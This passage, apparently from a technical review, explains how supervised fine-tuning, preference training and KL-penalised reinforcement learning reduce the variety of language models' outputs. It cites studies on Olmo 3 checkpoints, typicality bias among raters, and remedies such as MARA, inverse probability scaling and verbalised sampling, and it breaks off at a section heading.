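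### Why imitation can narrow a model

SFT raises the probability of the answers in its examples, and favours one over another only by how often each appears. If a third of the examples about coffee contained the mugging joke, a third the one about cold brew and a third something else, a model that learned them perfectly would keep all that variety. But if two models wrote all the examples, and both usually told the mugging joke, such a model would usually tell it too. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse or its opposite, and that the direction depends on the model and the data.

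Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in variety in the Think line to its two teachers, which came from related families and wrote similar answers, so the pupil learned a narrow range. Their comparison can't establish this by itself, since the Think and Instruct data differ in more than the number of teachers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) provide more direct support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They found that fine-tuning on model-written data from diverse sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's outputs.

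The number of teachers may also explain why DPO reduced variety so much less in Think than in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues argue that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so training on the pair changes the model little. A model with more variety left has more unusual answers for DPO to make less likely.

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that Think still had at that point and more than a third of what Instruct had, so the difference isn't just that Think had less to lose. The gap could come from the mechanism that Karouzos and colleagues describe or from the preference pairs, since the Instruct line's developers added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Nobody has trained the Think model on the Instruct pairs to test this. However, DPO slightly raised variety on three mathematics and programming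 tasks in the Think line and on one set of school mathematics problems in the Instruct line.

### Does reinforcement learning leave variety alone?

The 93% in the bottom row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the RL-Zero models had changed much less than the others overall. On school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right at a single attempt and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, as one would expect if nothing relevant had changed. A model that still performs like its base model will probably be about as varied too.

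The kind of reward still made some difference. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail test of a program leaves fewer ways to succeed than a check on the format of an answer.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of the other two lines, made Think slightly more varied on most tasks and Instruct slightly less varied. On the school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during this stage, the largest loss at any single stage other than SFT. The developers used the same method for both lines, with no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues propose that Think's variety was already at its minimum, which left room to recover lost answers, while Instruct still had variety to lose.

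### Fewer ideas in more varied words

The Vendi score measures how many effectively different answers a set contains. For sets of 16 answers, the base model scored about 3.4 and the finished models about 1.8. The score was lower still in mathematics, at 1.3 for the school problems, which means that 16 attempts at one of those problems contained hardly more variety than a single attempt.

The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt counted as 6.9 different ones, while the 16 from each finished model counted as about 2.6. Yet the judge model rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. A finished model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one good story, but a reader of all 16 would soon find them repetitive.

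The exact size of the loss depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The researchers set it to 0.6 for every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But any temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and the recommended setting for the base model is 1. At that setting, the base model would presumably have given more than 3.4 different answers.

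Variety of wording mostly did not fall. On the stories, a measure of distinct word sequences that corrects for length rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model was telling similar stories in different words. In tests by Shypula and colleagues, preference training did nearly the reverse, reducing variety of form and preserving variety of content. But they compared programs by their behaviour, and embeddings can miss differences in behaviour. Base models also tend to get stuck repeating whole sentences, especially at low temperatures, so some of the rise in variety of wording may only reflect the end of that repetition.

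In the Think line, embedding distance fell most on questions about contested topics (78%) and questions that invite common misconceptions (79%). On the contested topics, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several views or mere inconsistency.

### Switching off the reasoning

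Think differs from the base model in its format as well as its training. It writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer, and perhaps the reasoning leads it to the same conclusion every time. If so, the model might still be capable of variety, and a user could recover it by stopping the model from reasoning.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on all three Think checkpoints by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. On the six tasks whose answers a program can check, accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, with the largest falls on geometry and one of the programming tests. Variety hardly changed. It rose by 0.046 on the stories, where the gap between the base model and Think was 0.34, and by 0.025 on an instruction-following test, where the gap was 0.153.

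Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the format, which seems right for final answers. The test made the Think models answer without reasoning, which they had not been trained to do, but that would more likely make their answers more varied than keep them similar. The paper also claims that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. However, it tested only one change to how the model answers, and the failure of that change is weak evidence that others would fail.

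### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues also used the six checkable tasks to test whether training removes only mistakes. For each prompt, they measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. In a made-up example, variety falls by 0.20 among all answers between the base model and a trained one, and by 0.12 among correct answers. Then 60% of the loss is a narrowing of the correct answers, and the other 40% comes from the disappearance of errors.

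The real shares differ widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions with checkable rules | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

This pattern makes sense. An instruction such as "write about autumn without using commas" has endless correct answers, so training can remove a lot of legitimate variety. A short programming problem has fewer correct answers, and most of the variety in a weak model's attempts comes from different mistakes.

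The HumanEval figure may understate how much variety training removes, however, because embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and report that Think's were much more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models. On their scale, where 0 means identical structure, Think scored 0.53 on HumanEval and the other models scored 0.89 on MBPP. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores come from different benchmarks.

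Even the base model's correct answers to mathematics problems varied little. On the school problems, it got about 8.5 of 16 attempts right, and those counted as 1.7 different answers. The finished models got about 15 right, and across most of the six tasks their correct answers counted as between 1.3 and 1.6 different ones. This loss of variety was small compared with the gain in reliability.

Variety still matters to anyone who samples many answers and takes the most common one. Voting this way improved the base model's score on the school problems by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting improved its score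 by 15%, compared with 7% for Think without its reasoning. On the questions that invite misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### What the Olmo models can't show

None of these stages follows the InstructGPT recipe for RLHF. The reinforcement learning used mainly verifiable rewards, so no model of human preferences scored the answers. The DPO stage did train on preferred and rejected answers, but the pairs were largely synthetic. Most came from a method called Delta Learning, in which a stronger model writes the preferred answer and a weaker model writes the rejected one. Training on such pairs resembles imitation because it pulls a model towards the stronger model's way of writing. The 23% that Instruct lost at DPO is therefore weak evidence of what training on human comparisons would have done.

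The order of the stages also matters, because SFT always came first and so had the most variety to remove. The Think and Instruct lines ended within a few points of each other, although one lost nearly everything at SFT and the other lost a good part at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when variety is lost, but not how much remains. Two lines are little evidence for such a claim, and these two share their first stage. But if it's right, the 62% figure overstates SFT's importance, because a gentler SFT stage might only have left more variety for DPO to remove.

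All the checkpoints have 7 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have. The effect could well be larger in bigger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the narrowing caused by SFT gets worse with scale.

### Imitation, preference and second-hand narrowing

Imitation of narrow data can account for a large loss of variety without preference training. The Think model lost 62% of its variety during SFT, which uses no reward, so repeated exposure to a reward cannot have caused that loss. This weakens the comparison with habituation.

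Preference training also removes some variety, though the evidence for this comes mainly from other studies. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF, which did use human comparisons, started from an SFT model, so the drop in variety they measured within a prompt happened after SFT. The random numbers in West and Potts's test also became less evenly distributed in the stages after SFT. Olmo 3 adds that the size of this later loss depends on how much variety remains after SFT.

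The two causes also overlap more than the names of the stages suggest. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before the Olmo developers used its answers as examples, and DeepSeek-R1, another teacher model, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If rewards had reduced the variety of these models' answers, models trained to imitate those answers would also have less variety, and the loss would appear in the SFT column. Something similar may have happened to text-davinci-002. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train some SFT models on human writing and others on the output of preference-trained models, then apply the same reward model, built from human comparisons, to both groups.

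## Why does maximising a reward concentrate a model on few answers?

Narrow training data can explain much of the loss of variety during SFT. Training on a reward adds another cause, which would reduce variety even if the data were ideal.

Suppose raters compare two coffee jokes, the mugging joke (A) and one about cold brew (B), and 60% prefer A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A model that only maximises expected reward loses 0.41 points of reward whenever it tells B, so its best policy is to tell A every time. Any majority for A would lead to the same policy, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a majority of 51%.

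Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if training had tried every possible answer and the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In the example, the reward model accurately represents the 40% who prefer the cold brew joke, but a language model that maximises the reward never tells that joke.

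### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the best solution. For a single prompt, the model now maximises

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) is the same as β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the bottom of the fraction doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

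π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls the result well known, citing work from as early as 2010.

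Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

Suppose the reference model tells the two jokes equally often. With β = 1, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1, so the model tells A 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model tells A about 98% of the time. With β = 0.01, the odds are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

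Small values of β are common. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.001 as a typical setting, at which a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is to use a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no KL penalty. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. Developers often rescale rewards, so the figures for the two jokes don't apply directly to a real system with the same β.

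The formula for π* does not include the number of training updates. More updates may bring a model closer to π*, but π* stays the same unless the reward, the reference model or β changes. Habituation is different because the repetition itself weakens the response.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's odds

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 whatever β is, and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. If the reference model produces the mugging joke nine times as often as the cold brew joke, the optimal model does too, even if the penalty is weakened.

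Verifiable rewards usually score every correct answer 1 and every incorrect one 0. GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards as a second way to get a concentrated target, because a correct answer that was rare compared with another in the reference model remains so. But this target is no narrower among correct answers than the reference model was. Equal rewards therefore explain why perfect training would not add variety among correct answers, but not why training would remove it.

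When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good answers. One has a reward of 0.75, and the other has a reward of 1.0 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. At β ≈ 0.13, the two are equally likely in the optimal policy. Above that value, the lower-reward answer is more likely. Below it, the higher-reward answer is, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely as the other. Both answers have a good chance of appearing only within a fairly narrow range of β, so a stronger penalty doesn't always increase variety.

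### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalises the model for dropping answers that the reference model gives. In the usual account, which Lambert explains, reverse KL tends to concentrate the model on a single mode, or cluster of likely answers, while forward KL pushes it to cover them all. On this view, developers could protect variety by switching to forward KL.

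GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the contrast between reverse and forward KL is misleading here, because it describes models too simple to match their target. When a single bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks, for example, reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible enough model can match both peaks under either measure, so the result depends on whether the target itself has two peaks.

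Switching the penalty to forward KL also changes the target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. With unequal rewards, a small β still favours the best answer, though much less steeply. For the two jokes, the formula gives A about 89% of outputs at β = 0.1 and just under 99% at β = 0.01. The forward penalty therefore doesn't prevent concentration, but it does preserve far more of the minority answer than the reverse one at the same β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful there.

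### Some probability for every answer

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse by leaving every possible output with some probability. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) credits the penalty with reducing mode collapse in image generation, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01 and 0.02.

At the optimum, any answer that the reference model can give remains possible, because an exponential is never zero and the rewards are finite. But its probability can be so small that the answer never appears in practice. At β = 0.01, a system that told a billion jokes a second would tell the cold brew joke about once every 13 years.

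Even a slight but consistent preference among raters, such as a taste for familiar text, could have a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer only 1% of the time. That answer makes up 99% of the optimum once its reward exceeds every other answer's by about 9.2β. With β = 0.01, that is a lead of 0.092, which corresponds to raters preferring it by 52 to 48.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They group solutions into strategies, which are sets of solutions that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. Even if the reference model uses every strategy, the probability that the optimal policy places on a single strategy approaches 1 as the gap between the best and second-best reward grows relative to β. The result also holds for Jensen-Shannon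 divergence, another common penalty.

Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty differently, by treating the optimum as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the revised belief. On this reading, RLHF updates a whole distribution rather than searching for one best answer. They conclude that the KL penalty avoids distribution collapse and explains how trained models keep the original's fluency and diversity.

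The mathematics is the same as above and is correct, but the conclusion about diversity follows only if the evidence is weak. The raters favour A by 1.5 to 1. Setting β to 0.1 treats this as though ten independent sources had each favoured A by that ratio, and setting it to 0.01 as though a hundred had. Anyone with that much evidence should be nearly certain of A, but the raters didn't provide it.

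The Bayesian reading is still useful because it separates choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. Korbak and colleagues point out that either step can go wrong. A model's answers might lack variety because the target distribution does, or because training failed to reach a more varied target.

### Choosing a more varied target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by adjusting the reward, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It treats an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then gets the reward

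r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

so the rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, and every good answer ends up equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

The first test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had to output either 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often.

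A harder test used Qwen3-1.7B, real user prompts and a reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues then measured variety on a separate set of creative prompts, along with the score from a second reward model that had played no part in training. They compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, both of which score an answer against others to the same prompt:

| Training | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding distance | Score from second reward model |
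|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

MARA did best on quality, but the evidence on variety is mixed. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version's count clearly differs from the others, and embedding distance didn't improve. One possible reason is that MARA gives equal probability to individual texts rather than to ideas. If one joke has a hundred good wordings and another has ten, the first gets ten times the probability.

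When used to design drug molecules, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, for example 6,834 against 6,569 on one task, but did not clearly increase their structural variety.

Xiao and colleagues instead want the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it on questions of opinion or taste, so an answer that 60% of people prefer should make up 60% of outputs. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme failure, in which the model almost never gives the answers a minority prefers.

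The standard KL penalty can't guarantee such a match, even with a perfect reward model, because the optimum still depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model produces the cold brew joke nine times in ten, the optimum at β = 1 produces the mugging joke only 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. At β = 0.1 the figure is 87%. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem, because training still moves the model toward the wrong optimum.

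Up to terms that don't affect the optimum, the only penalty that gives the right distribution is −log π(y), whose average is the model's entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, with no reference model and no β to tune.

In practice, the reference model also keeps the text readable. OPT-1.3B, one of the models trained without it, picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if each of these scored 50 points below a good joke, without the reference model they would together be more than 10²⁵ times as likely as the joke. The trained OPT model did produce unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each next token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

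Xiao and colleagues solved this with a version that applies the entropy term only to meaningful text and heavily penalises the rest. Their method reduced the mismatch between the trained model and people's preferences as the reward model estimates them, but a large mismatch remains. The KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

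### How the odds move during training

So far the argument has been about where training should end up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path instead. They consider a model that simply picks one of several outcomes and adjusts its preferences in small steps to raise its expected reward, which they call expected return. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

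p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here a_i is the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the model's current average reward. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, because the model learns about an outcome only when it samples it. Good answers that are common therefore get more reinforcement than equally good rare ones.

Suppose a model tells the mugging joke 40% of the time, tells the cold brew joke 20% of the time and botches the rest. Either joke earns a reward of 1 and a botched attempt earns 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both jokes have an advantage of 0.4. Each joke's update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the mugging joke and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the cold brew joke. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens, although raters like them equally.

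In the example, the odds grow more slowly than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues say makes collapse inevitable. As the botched attempts disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero, so the odds change more and more slowly. Under the equation, they go from 2 to 1 at the start to about 10 to 1 after 100 units of time and about 100 to 1 after 10,000. If every outcome had the same reward, including the failures, all the advantages would be zero and the odds would not change.

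The objective also isn't the only cause, as the paper's title suggests. Any mixture of the two jokes without botched attempts has the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't favour one joke over the other. The drift comes from the update rule. Under the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, the log-odds change at the rate r_i − r_j, so equally good jokes would keep their odds. A KL penalty would also pull the odds back towards the reference model's, though only weakly if β is small.

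Sinha and colleagues' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, estimated from its frequency in a batch. This cancels the extra reinforcement for common outcomes. In the example, the odds move back towards even. In general, the model settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 would end up at odds of 2 to 1.

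After training on three puzzles with known sets of valid solutions, Gemma-3 4B could find more of those solutions with the scaling than with ordinary GRPO. The share it found rose from 16% to 44% in a task on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% in one on three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% in one on logical formulas. But the method needs fairly large batches. With only four answers per batch, the causal-graph score was 18%, hardly better than GRPO's 16%.

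It would be harder to use with human preferences. The zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards is arbitrary, but shifting it would change the scaled target. For example, rewards of 1 and 2 give odds of 1 to 2, but adding 10 to both makes the odds nearly even. Someone would also have to decide which texts count as the same outcome, which is easy for causal graphs but much harder for jokes.

Repetition does play a role in this account, since each update makes a common answer more common and so more likely to receive the next update. But here repetition strengthens the model's tendency to give that answer, which is the opposite of habituation.

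### What training runs reach

A real training run starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, often far from the optimum. In the creative test, GRPO and RLOO reduced the number of distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88 respectively, although the formula can predict near-certainty for small β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading describes training as it converges. It adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference model.

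Runs can also end up more concentrated than the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2. The optimum has the same odds in every run, so it can't explain this difference. The self-reinforcing updates that Sinha and colleagues describe could explain it, if chance gave one number an early lead.

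A model may also concentrate on few answers because it can't represent its target. With verifiable rewards and a very small β, the target is close to the reference model with its mistakes removed, which could be very varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when no setting of the model's weights gives exactly that distribution. Suppose the choice is between a varied model that is right 95% of the time and a narrow one that is always right but whose KL divergence from the reference model is larger by 5. The narrow model's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL penalty is 5β higher, so training favours it whenever β is below 0.01. The usual intuition about reverse KL does apply in this case, because the model can't match its target.

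Experiments with the strength of the penalty give no simple rule either. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.04 in mathematics training delayed a collapse in performance but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *SAGE* (2026), reviewing work on verifiable rewards, finds that weakening or removing the penalty can improve pass@k, though it often makes training unstable. A smaller β may not always reduce variety, because a weaker penalty also leaves a model freer to find solutions that the reference model rarely gives.

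## Do raters prefer typical text, and does that narrow the model?

When two answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the odds that the reference model gave them. This preserves the cold brew joke's odds only if raters score it as highly as an equally funny rival. Zhang and colleagues argued in October 2025 that raters often don't. They hypothesise that raters systematically favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, which they call typicality bias.

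If they are right, a better reward model would not solve the problem, because it would only copy the raters' taste more accurately. Skobelev and colleagues add that collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias.

The idea that raters prefer typical text comes from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like something more as they encounter it more often. Research on processing fluency suggests that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. They use these findings to motivate the hypothesis but did not test which of these effects, if any, influence raters.

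Mere exposure strengthens a favourable response through repetition, whereas habituation weakens it. The rater, rather than the model, has also had the repeated exposure to conventional jokes. Raters' familiarity with these jokes could therefore help make a model repetitive without any habituation in the model itself.

### From a slight bias to a narrow model

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

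r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The base model's probabilities serve as a proxy for familiarity, because the model has learned from a huge amount of text which phrases usually follow which. The number α is the strength of the bias. The last term, ε(x), is noise that affects every answer to a prompt equally, so it doesn't change comparisons between them. With α = 0.2, an answer that is ten times as likely under the base model gets 0.46 more reward than an equally good rival, so raters prefer it 61% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

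The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Putting the biased reward into that expression produces the factor exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels. Training to the optimum therefore raises the base model's probabilities for those answers to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 1.

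Suppose a base model tells three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.93. Lowering β to 0.01 raises γ to 21, and the second joke then appears about once in 46,000 answers.

The derivation assumes that the base model is also the reference model for the KL penalty. When the reference is the SFT model, as it was for InstructGPT, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. Familiar answers still gain probability, but the result is no longer a power of either model's distribution.

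### What raters chose

The main test used HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They estimated how well typicality, measured as the average log-probability per token under a base model, predicted which answer raters found more helpful.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had just under a 60% chance of a higher helpfulness rating. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

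They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections and counted how often each of five smaller base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. These checks are weaker because most of the collections lack separate correctness ratings to adjust for. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

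The lowest rates, 51.6% to 56.4%, came from human comparisons of summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but the summaries fell below that range with two of the five base models. With 2,500 pairs, sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest rate could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues measured their largest losses of variety on summarization as well. A large loss doesn't seem to require a strong preference for typical text, although even a weak preference could matter when β is small.

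### How much can the bias explain?

The HelpSteer result is a correlation, and answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation. A base model trained mostly on competent writing would probably assign a higher probability to the clearer answer, so raters who cared only about quality could still produce a positive α.

The published figures imply that the gap in typicality between two answers varies about twice as much in the full set as in the pairs matched for correctness. Answers that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in typicality, as we'd expect if base-model probability partly tracks quality. A cleaner test would be to show raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in how familiar the wording is.

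It's also hard to get from these estimates to a value of γ. The formula needs a bonus on the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates come from averages per token. For answers that all have T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α / (β · T)

Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the original formula gives γ = 6.7. For answers of 100 tokens, the corrected value is only about 1.06, which would change the three jokes' shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to 51%, 30% and 19%. But at β = 0.001, the corrected value is also 6.7. Zhang and colleagues claim only that γ is greater than 1, and their estimates don't establish how much greater.

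Whatever the size of γ, the hypothesis predicts that the trained model's most likely answer among equally good ones should also have been the base model's most likely, because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. West and Potts's random-number results fit this prediction, since 7 was already the most likely number for the base models. The early OpenAI models don't fit, because the most likely number for text-davinci-002 differed from davinci's, but text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF, so it doesn't test the formula directly.

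A taste for the familiar less easily explains the repetition in models' fiction. Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and the three answers they print all open with the disappearance of a woman named Elara. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as typical of Google's Gemma models and Elias as typical of some others. Elara is a rare name in most English fiction, so readers are unlikely to have favoured it for its familiarity. A shared human taste also doesn't explain why different models have different favourites. The same paper mentions a more direct cause for one pattern, the recurrent stories about Elias and a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in the data that one open model had learned from after its base training.

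Typicality bias also can't explain the variety lost before training uses preference data. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at each stage of training. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred during SFT.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a related failure in a model trained without RLHF. They told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, and made 200 separate requests. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares, so a model that always chose A in this example would have an error of 0.3. Over five such tasks, Mistral-7B's average error rose from 0.20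 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version, which its developers say was tuned with SFT alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training did include RLHF, it rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

Typicality bias could plausibly contribute to the narrowing that follows SFT, but the evidence doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that it plays "a central role" in mode collapse.

### Asking for several answers at once

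Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalised sampling. Instead of prompting the model with "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The user, or a program, can then pick one at random or according to the stated probabilities.

The argument assumes a model that always gives its most likely output. When asked for one joke, it gives the most likely joke; when asked for a list, it gives the most likely list, which contains several jokes; and when asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives the most likely description of a range of jokes. The paper proves that such a description could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, whereas drawing evenly from a list generally could not. The proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities, so it shows what the method could achieve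 in principle.

In the experiments, every method produced 30 answers per topic, and the list methods produced them five at a time. The diversity scores are averages over models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
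|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Embedding diversity | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embedding diversity | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embedding diversity | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalised sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as separate requests, as measured by embeddings. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones, which sometimes wrote worse answers when they also had to give probabilities.

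Asking for a plain list accounts for between 59% (stories) and 89% (jokes) of the improvement on that measure. In the human ratings, the plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes but hardly helped for stories, where raters noticed a difference only when the request also asked for probabilities.

### Are the probabilities needed?

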